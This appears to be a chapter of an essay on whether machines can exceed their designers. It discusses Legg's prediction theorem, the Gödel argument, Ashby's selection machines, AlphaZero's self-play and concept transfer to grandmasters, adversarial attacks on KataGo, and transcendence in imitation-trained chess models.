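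They built a version of this that a computer can run. A program makes up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, and uses it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. It then blanks out the entries for some of the symbols and prints what is left of the table, followed by the sequence. The program never estimates a probability, since it has the whole table. To predict the sequence well, a network has to use the visible entries and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The networks' final loss matched the lowest achievable by doing both. Their epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. The networks had thus learned a method that the program behind their data did not contain.

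When the researchers hid some of the starting cells of a Rule 30 automaton, the computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Still, step 3 is meant to hold for anything derived from a source, and the automaton is a small, fully specified source that a learner exceeds.

### What the measure does not promise

Epiplexity measures how much structure of any kind a learner takes from data. A network could learn a great deal about Rule 54 without getting better at anything else. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular task.

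The proven part of the theory is also modest. Assuming the usual cryptographic conjectures hold, the paper shows that some kinds of data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a gigabyte of data, that minimum is a few dozen bits, up to a constant factor, whereas AlphaZero's network takes up megabytes. The proof also gives no way of finding such data. The paper describes as likely, but does not prove, that there is no general limit on how much more structure a program's output can have than the program itself. The large figures all come from experimental estimates.

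Later work suggests that the estimates are useful, within limits. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trained networks first on program-generated data and then on ordinary text. Across quite different sources of programs, higher epiplexity tended to accompany better prediction of Wikipedia articles afterwards (a rank correlation of −0.64 with prediction error). The measure was less good at ranking programs from a single search. In two of three searches, the program kept after the fifth round had more epiplexity than the final program, but the final program led to better results. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose and generate training data, and reports improvements over the best earlier methods.

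The theorems of Shannon and Kolmogorov cannot rule out a machine surpassing people, because they describe an observer with unlimited time, which neither people nor machines have. None of this shows that a machine can surpass people.

### Legg's theorem

A more serious candidate for step 3 concerns ability itself. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines how complex a program must be to predict well.

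His sequences are endless strings of 0s and 1s that some program can print, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The predictor may use as much time and memory as it likes. The theorem is that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

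$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

for some constant *c* that does not depend on *p* or *n*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof is short. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence ω against it. Run *p* before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite of its guess. Show it that symbol, and again write down the opposite of its guess. Continue in this way forever:

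$$\omega_{k+1} = 1 - p(\omega_1 \omega_2 \dots \omega_k)$$

The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns ω. But ω is not much more complex than *p*, because a program that prints ω needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. Hence *K*(ω) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*. If *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then ω must be more complex than *n*. Therefore *n* < *K*(ω) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*.

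If a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the construction produces 101010…, a simple pattern on which every guess is wrong. A predictor that expects the symbols to alternate handles that sequence but keeps failing on 1111….

This is the most credible mathematical version of step 3 I know, because it limits what a program can learn by how much information it contains.

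If programmers write a predictor of a thousand bits, there is a sequence with a complexity of roughly a thousand bits that it will never learn to predict, however much of the sequence it is given. Legg extends the result to reinforcement learning, since a system that learns from rewards has to predict them. He also shows that the limit is nearly exact, because some predictors only slightly more complex than *n* bits can learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits.

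However, he also proves that a simple predictor can learn *some* sequences of any complexity. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a billion random bits come first. A slightly better program looks for repetition, so it can learn a sequence that repeats a random block of a billion bits forever. The program is short and its author never saw the block, so the complexity came from the data, as the slope did in the line-fitting program.

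So the theorem rules out a short program that learns everything up to a high complexity, but not one that learns things far more complex than itself. How much this matters depends on which sequences are out of reach, and Legg describes a fixed, short predictor that can fail only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of length *n* or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and copies the next symbol from the first of them in alphabetical order. It eventually learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

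The predictor is just as impractical. After a hundred symbols, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. So a short learning rule can, in principle, learn any pattern that anyone could generate, but the computation would again take too long.

### Data, chance and brains

More data from the same sequence would not loosen the bound, because Legg already gives the predictor an unlimited supply. Data from elsewhere could, if the predictor learned from them before the sequence began, because the theorem defines *p* as the predictor at that point. If a short learning rule has already processed a terabyte of text, photographs and measurements, the Kolmogorov bound allows the resulting predictor to be about as complex as the terabyte. The limit on the trained system can then be far higher than the complexity of anything its programmers typed. The extra complexity is not necessarily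 useful, since a terabyte of noise would raise the limit just as far.

Tossing coins while predicting does not help either. Whoever builds the hostile sequence can simulate the predictor, estimate which symbol it is less likely to guess, and use that symbol next, so the predictor does no better than chance. One could instead toss the coins beforehand and store the results in the program. But Legg's nearly optimal predictor depends on a single number of about *n* bits, and coin tosses would produce the right number about once in 2ⁿ attempts. Recognizing the right number would also be hard. Legg proves that once *n* passes a certain size, which he puts on the order of 1,000, a given consistent system of axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*.

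He does not discuss human brains, but the theorem applies to them too. If a program could in principle reproduce a woman's guesses, a machine running that program could always show her the opposite of what she was about to guess. Her genes would not prevent this. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, so any complexity she has beyond that must come mostly from experience. A trained network becomes more complex than its code in the same way, by learning from data.

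A defender can escape this by denying that any program could reproduce a person's guesses. The best-known argument for that denial comes from logic.

### The Gödel argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer can check every step. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. He assigned a number to every formula, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence *G* that amounts to "this system does not prove *G*". A consistent system cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

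The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it further, notably in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove everything a human mathematician can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so it amounts to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence.
3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence.
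4. The mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine does not match the mathematician, and the same goes for any other machine.

If this works, the defender has the difference in kind that step 4 of the origin argument requires, and no extra speed or memory could remove it.

Turing had already answered an argument of this type in 1950, calling it the mathematical objection. He agreed that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. He also noted that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another may well get it right. In a 1947 lecture, he had argued that the theorems concern machines that never make mistakes, and so do not limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes does. Abramson considers Turing's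 replies straightforward, despite recent claims to the contrary.

Hilary Putnam, in a 1960 objection that Abramson quotes in a note, disputed the claim that the mathematician can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. She can prove only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To prove the sentence itself, she would also have to prove that the machine is consistent, and Putnam thought it unlikely that she could "if T is very complicated", where *T* is the machine.

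This seems to me the decisive point.

Mathematicians have proved simple systems consistent, but those proofs use stronger assumptions, which a different machine can also use. Nobody knows how to begin such a proof for a network with billions of parameters trained on text full of contradictions, and such a network is probably inconsistent.

A familiar reply puts a person in the machine's place, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can consistently assert it. Few people would conclude from this that everyone else has a higher kind of mind than Lucas.

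In the later version of his argument, Penrose concludes more carefully that mathematicians do not find truths by a procedure they could know to be sound. Even if he is right, they may be using a procedure that is too complicated for them to check, or one that sometimes gives wrong answers. Both seem quite likely, because the brain evolved for other purposes.

### Can a rule system discover its own limits?

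In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, independent researcher Buono (2026) tries to apply Gödel to AI but makes a narrower claim. Buono argues that a finite system of rules can never originate the theorem that asserts its own limits, though it could understand the theorem if somebody supplied it from outside. On this view, an AI system that mentions its limitations is passing on what people have told it.

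Buono's main example is a system with two rules for addition:

$$0 + x \to x, \qquad s(x) + y \to s(x + y)$$

where *s*(*x*) is the number after *x*. The rules reduce any sum of ordinary numbers to a single number. Now add two unknown constants, *a* and *b*. Neither rule applies to *a* + *b*, because *a* is neither 0 nor the successor of anything, and *b* + *a* is stuck for the same reason. The two expressions are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but the system can never turn one into the other. Nor can it state that it is stuck, since its rules rewrite sums and do not describe rules. Buono then uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence about such limits that a consistent and sufficiently expressive system can neither prove nor refute.

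The example is correct, but the general claim does not follow from it. The addition system cannot describe its rules because it is too weak to describe much. Stronger systems can describe theirs using Gödel's numbering, and they can prove that if they are consistent, there is a truth they cannot prove. This is Putnam's conditional, a theorem about the system's own limits derived from its own axioms. However, such a system cannot prove that it is consistent.

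Two of the supporting steps also fail. Buono asserts that a computer can decide whether a statement is derivable because it can list all derivations. Because the list never ends, searching it can confirm that a statement is derivable but not that it is underivable. He also argues that a finite system cannot contain a representation of itself, since this would require an infinite hierarchy of levels. But Gödel's numbering is a finite representation of that kind, and the paper relies on it elsewhere.

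In the appendix on language models, Buono considers the objection that humans are finite too, and agrees that human reasoning has the same limit if one models it as a finite system of rules. He says he does not mean to show that language models are specially limited. He also grants that an extended system may prove the sentence the original could not, though it will have an unprovable sentence of its own. This would allow a machine to go beyond the system its makers gave it, and then beyond the next one, without ever reaching a final system that proves everything.

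To show that a limit of this kind applies only to machines, someone would have to prove that human thought follows no computable procedure. Such a proof would be remarkable, but it would not depend on where a machine's rules and knowledge come from. It would apply equally to a computer that had formed by chance, without any human input.

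## Random variation, selection and self-play

Chance plays a part in a more practical answer to the origin argument. In 1952 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already said that such a machine "might well defeat the program designer". But a machine may win just by calculating faster than its designer, and Samuel later claimed no more than that for his checkers program. Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could play by better principles than any its designer could give it.

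The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a selection of Ashby's papers, connects this question with the argument from design for the existence of God, which assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its maker put into it. This assumption is close to step 3 of the origin argument.

Ashby's answer was to let the machine make up rules of play at random, most of them useless, try each one in actual games, and keep only those that got good results. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the randomness, but Ashby's machine also learns from the results of its games, which can give it information about chess that its designer may not have. The editor therefore counts the environment as a second designer, which goes on improving the machine after the first has finished.

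For example, suppose that one random rule in 1,000 is better than the best rule the designer can think of. The probability of finding at least one such rule in *n* trials is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^n$$

If one in 1,000 random variations of a rule is better than the original, the chance of finding at least one such variation is 63% after 1,000 trials and 95% after 3,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the better rule will look like. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰, and those bits come from the results of the games.

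However, the machine has to be able to tell which rules are better. Suppose it plays ten games with each new rule against the designer's best and keeps any rule that wins at least eight. A rule exactly as good as the designer's will pass by luck about 5.5% of the time. If all the ordinary rules were that good, about 160 of the 3,000 would pass, far outnumbering the two or three that are better. The machine could identify the better ones by playing several hundred more games with each rule that passed, which is easy in chess.

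### Amplifying selection

In a later paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby argued that solving a problem always means selecting the answer from all the possible answers. Producing candidates is easy. He calculated that 73 binary digits are enough to write down a particular trigonometric equation of 13 symbols. If the turns that molecules take after collisions are read as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may produce it too, along with any number of false equations. After learning some mathematics, the child becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false ones.

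Ashby raises the origin argument, calls it "clearly plausible" and answers it with a comparison to mechanical power. Medieval engineers, who knew about levers and pulleys, could have argued that no machine will ever amplify a man's power, since a machine gives out no more work than a man puts in. Yet a single stoker can keep a factory running by shovelling coal. The stoker supplies only the work of lifting the coal and the burning coal supplies the rest, so energy is still conserved.

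Selection can also happen in two stages, when a person chooses something or someone that then makes a further selection. A gardener, for example, chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby also imagines choosing between the only two plumbers he knows, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The sieve is the better example because it works without anyone knowing which stones are in the soil, whereas the secretary only looks up a number in a directory that people compiled.

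Ashby's Homeostat was a working machine of this kind. It consisted of four interacting boxes of electrical components, and its goal was to hold four needles steady at their central positions. If they strayed, it changed its own connections at random until the needles settled again. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without knowing in advance which would work.

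Random search is slow, and Ashby devoted much of the paper to this problem. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and each part has 100 possible values. Testing every combination at one a second would take a number of years almost 2,000 digits long. If the machine can judge each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day. Most problems probably fall between these extremes. Ashby thought that search is much faster where small changes to a solution have small effects, because the machine can then start from a fair solution and improve it gradually. He said the same of Darwinian evolution. Chess is a bad case because moving a rook by one square can change the whole game, and he warned that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

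DeepMind's programs largely avoided this difficulty by storing what they learned in the parameters of a neural network. Moves in Go and chess are discrete, but a parameter can change by as little as a thousandth, which changes the network's scores for possible moves only slightly.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The first versions of the program AlphaGo learned from the moves of human experts before playing against themselves. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and learned from no human games.

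It has a single neural network with parameters θ. Given a position *s* and the moves that led to it, the network produces two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here **p** lists a probability for each move, and *v* estimates the outcome, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At first θ is random, so neither is useful.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first carries out a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. At each step, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

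$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

*P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *Q*(*a*) is the average of the value estimates from those simulations, and *k* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes this estimate in the average for each move that led there.

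Suppose there are only two moves, *k* is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. After 100 simulations, A has had 80 with an average of 0.1, and B has had 20 with an average of 0.3. The formula gives A about 0.19 and B about 0.44, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay the same, B will have received about 92% of the simulations by the end, even though the network gave A the higher probability, because the positions that follow B scored better in the search.

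The program then chooses its move based on these shares, which form a second list of probabilities, **π**. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game, it stores **π** and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 otherwise.

The network learns by reducing the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

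on batches of 2,048 positions from the last 500,000 games. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network put the value at 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term penalises the network for disagreeing with the search. In the two-move example it is about 1.14, and it would fall to 0.28 if the network changed its probabilities to 8% for A and 92% for B. The last term discourages very large parameters. For each batch, the learning rule works out how the loss depends on every parameter and moves each of them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

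The improved network makes the next search better, and the better search gives the network better moves to imitate. Comparing the network with its own search would not be enough, because both could be wrong about Go in the same way. The process also needs the results of finished games, which are scored under the actual rules.

The program's training includes both Ashby's random variation and selection. At the start of each search in self-play, the program mixes noise into the network's probabilities, with a weight of one quarter, so that it may try any legal move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to **π**. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass this test by chance about one time in fifty.

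### What it achieved and what people supplied

In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, under the same time controls as the Lee Sedol match. A second, larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used almost the same method but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

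Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was oddly slow to learn ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human beginners pick up almost at once.

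Part of its strength was calculation, so Ashby's distinction is still relevant. The ratings make it possible to roughly separate calculation from the rest of its strength. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The 40-day version scored 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it, when it played whatever move the network gave the highest probability. The lower score is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using 176 graphics processors. The network reached that score without looking ahead, so its wins at that level cannot have come from out-calculating its opponents.

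People still supplied a good deal:

- the rules of Go, which the program used to simulate moves and score finished games
- a network whose layout matched the board, based on designs for recognising images
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference in Go
- the search procedure, the loss and the learning rule, with settings tuned in a preliminary run

They supplied no games, openings or advice about what makes a position good. They even left out the usual ban on filling in one's own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. The list confirms step 1 of the origin argument, but a beginner could not learn from it how to beat a professional.

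AlphaZero, which learned almost nothing by Kolmogorov's measure, is a more general version of the same method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
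|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent in a match of 100 games | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times are less impressive than they sound, because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. One such chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. Stockfish, a champion chess program whose rules for judging positions came from human experts, examined far more positions than AlphaZero did. It looked at 70 million a second, while AlphaZero looked at 80,000.

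AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game test. It continually updated a single network, so it no longer kept or rejected whole players the way Ashby's machine kept or rejected whole rules. Selection took place among moves during the search and through the results of games.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts have close counterparts in AlphaZero's network, though it was trained without human games. A defender of the origin argument can say that AlphaZero merely applies these familiar ideas more accurately. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not yet have, and then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

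Inside the network, every position becomes a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction *v* in the space of such lists, so that *v*·*z* measures how strongly the concept is present. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected, and looked for the simplest direction that explained the preference:

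$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Here *z*⁺ comes from the chosen line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

This method produces many directions, most of them useless. The researchers therefore used positions that illustrated each candidate concept to try to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for it. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether they could reproduce each remaining direction better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of those.

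Each grandmaster worked on puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried four new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

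Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king. If Black later goes after material, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but according to Schut and colleagues, the way these elements worked together in such positions was new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

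The study is small and is presented as a proof of concept. "Solved" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move. The lesson may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, and there was no control group that took both tests without it. The reported standard error is 0.12 for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Eight rises, three ties and two falls in whole numbers of puzzles would imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result looks less certain than reported, though still probably more than luck. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a grandmaster who failed to learn a concept that puts space ahead of material. He found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another one afterwards.

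If the result holds up, AlphaZero had ideas that the best human players did not know but that some of those players could learn from a handful of examples. The ideas had not come from the players' teachers or books, or from the program's designers.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play can also leave surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by a method like AlphaZero's. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and learned only from its own side of the games. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

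The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that did not search. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not lose this way, and trained a second attacker. The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting that made KataGo much stronger than any human. Even with ten million simulations per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games.

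The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professional Go players, but they lost to human amateurs. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and Wang and colleagues report that human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, a program learns only from the games it plays against copies of itself. If neither copy ever builds towards such a ring, neither loses a game by misjudging one. The evaluator scored every game correctly, but it hardly ever had to score some kinds of game. Ashby's mechanism has the same limit, because selection can only work on what variation produces.

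Attempts to repair KataGo had only partly succeeded by 2024. Its developer added examples of the attacks to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. The researchers retrained an earlier attacker, which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, again at 4,096 simulations per move. The developer then added positions from that attack, but the researchers found another form of the ring that beat the May 2024 version. They also found an unrelated trick that begins by making KataGo give away two stones. The extra training seems to have made attacks harder and perhaps narrowed their range, but KataGo remained weak in positions that humans handle easily.

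"Superhuman" in Go therefore means better than people against the usual sort of opponent, and perhaps much worse against an unusual one. This is a serious qualification, but it does not help the origin argument. KataGo's designers could have programmed it to count the free points around a ring of stones. It understood this part of the game less well than they did and almost everything else better, and a limit set by its designers would not explain either result.

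### Where no cheap evaluator exists

AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules of Go determine the result of each one without error and with very little computation. Few activities have results that are so easy to judge. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the full state of the game. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

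If the 3,000 random rules were drafts of a novel that each took five hours to read, reading them all once would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. If they were treatments for a slowly progressing disease, every trial would need patients and might harm them.

Errors in a test are a worse problem than its cost. Luck in chess evens out over several hundred games, but a reader who overrates long words will overrate them again on a second reading. Suppose a test accepts every good candidate but has a fixed bias that also lets through one bad candidate in a hundred. If three of 3,000 candidates are good, about 30 bad ones will pass with them, so ten out of every eleven that pass are bad. Repeating the test does not help, because the same 30 will pass again. With more candidates, the machine will find more ways to pass the test but may get no better at the task.

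Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on society. His example was a search for a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Official statistics could show whether a society met these targets, but each trial would take years, and a police state might meet them. Ashby suggested searching in a model instead of in real society. That saves time, but selection then favours whatever works in the model, including anything that works only because the model is wrong. The method suits mathematics and programming better, because a proof checker or a set of software tests can evaluate an attempt quickly. AlphaEvolve, a later system that varies computer programs and keeps the best, depends on this kind of automatic scoring.

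Where only people can judge the results, selection is limited by how well they can judge rather than by how well they can do the work. Many readers who could never write a good novel can tell that one draft is better than another. A machine that relied on their choices could in principle come to write better than any of them, improving until they could no longer tell which draft was better.

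## Learning from human examples and outperforming their authors

A program that plays Go against itself can overtake people because it can score its attempts using the rules of the game. Imitation provides no such score. A base model, which is a language model before any reinforcement learning, only learns to predict the next word of its training text, so it isn't rewarded for being right where the text is wrong. Step 3 of the origin argument looks strongest for imitation, and it has been proved for one kind of imitator.

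The proof comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. Suppose that *k* experts answer questions, and that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a reward, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward of someone who answers according to *f*. If the training data mix the experts equally, an ideal imitator with unlimited data learns their average:

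$$\hat{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Transcendence means that the imitator scores higher than every expert it learned from:

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

But the imitator's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, their perfect imitator scores 60.

The theorem assumes that the imitator gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do, that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the test contains only questions of the kind the experts answered. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to exceed the limit, each of which drops one of these assumptions.

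### Averaging out errors

Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A judge picked at random is right 60% of the time, but the probability that at least 51 of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,101-j} \approx 0.98$$

If the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook, they may all get the same 40 questions in every 100 wrong. The majority is then right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge, however many judges there are.

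A language model can produce the result of such a vote without anyone holding one. It gives every possible next word a probability, then draws a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of the players in a chess position find the good move, and the others are spread evenly over ten different blunders. A model that imitates these players finds the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 82% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at temperatures close to zero. But if 45% of the players had made the same blunder, the model would practically always make it at temperatures close to zero.

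Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in a game's written record. The models had no access to a board, a rule book or the players' ratings, and each learned only from games by players below a certain rating. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

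| Highest rating in the training games | Rating reached at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no clear gain over the players |

By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to score about 93% of the points. The first model would therefore have easily beaten the best player it had learned from, but only at low temperature. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and because they blunder in different ways, the vote removes those blunders.

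To explain the third model's failure, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Players rated 1500 probably share gaps in their understanding, and a vote among them cannot correct mistakes they all make. The data fit this account, since players' choices of move varied less in the games with higher rating caps. However, the researchers could only measure this in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

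They also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find new solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising", and they present no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. A defender of the origin argument can add that the players could have held the vote themselves, so although the model outplayed each of them, it might not outplay them as a group.

Abreu and colleagues found that a vote can work even when most of the voters are wrong. They kept the structure of a database of real facts but invented new names for its people and places, so that a language model could not already know the answers. They simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held a false belief of the right type about every other fact, such as the wrong country for a person's birth. After training on 10 million short paragraphs by 100 such experts, the model GPT-2 completed more than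 80% of the facts correctly.

On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed near 20%, as the theorem predicts. Real misconceptions are rarely spread over so many different answers.

### Picking the right expert

People who share a misconception may still write less about the subject than people who understand it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the text about cryptography, a model that simply imitates this text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time in both fields. It outperforms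 both people without lowering the temperature. If each had instead written 80% of the text about the other's field, the model would score 58%.

Abreu and colleagues state the general condition for two experts, *a* and *b*:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here *r* is how well an expert does on question *x*, and *g* is the share of the text about *x* that this expert wrote. The condition is that experts who know more about a subject tend to write more about it. This is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

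In their simulation, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different specialities. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about areas outside their specialities.

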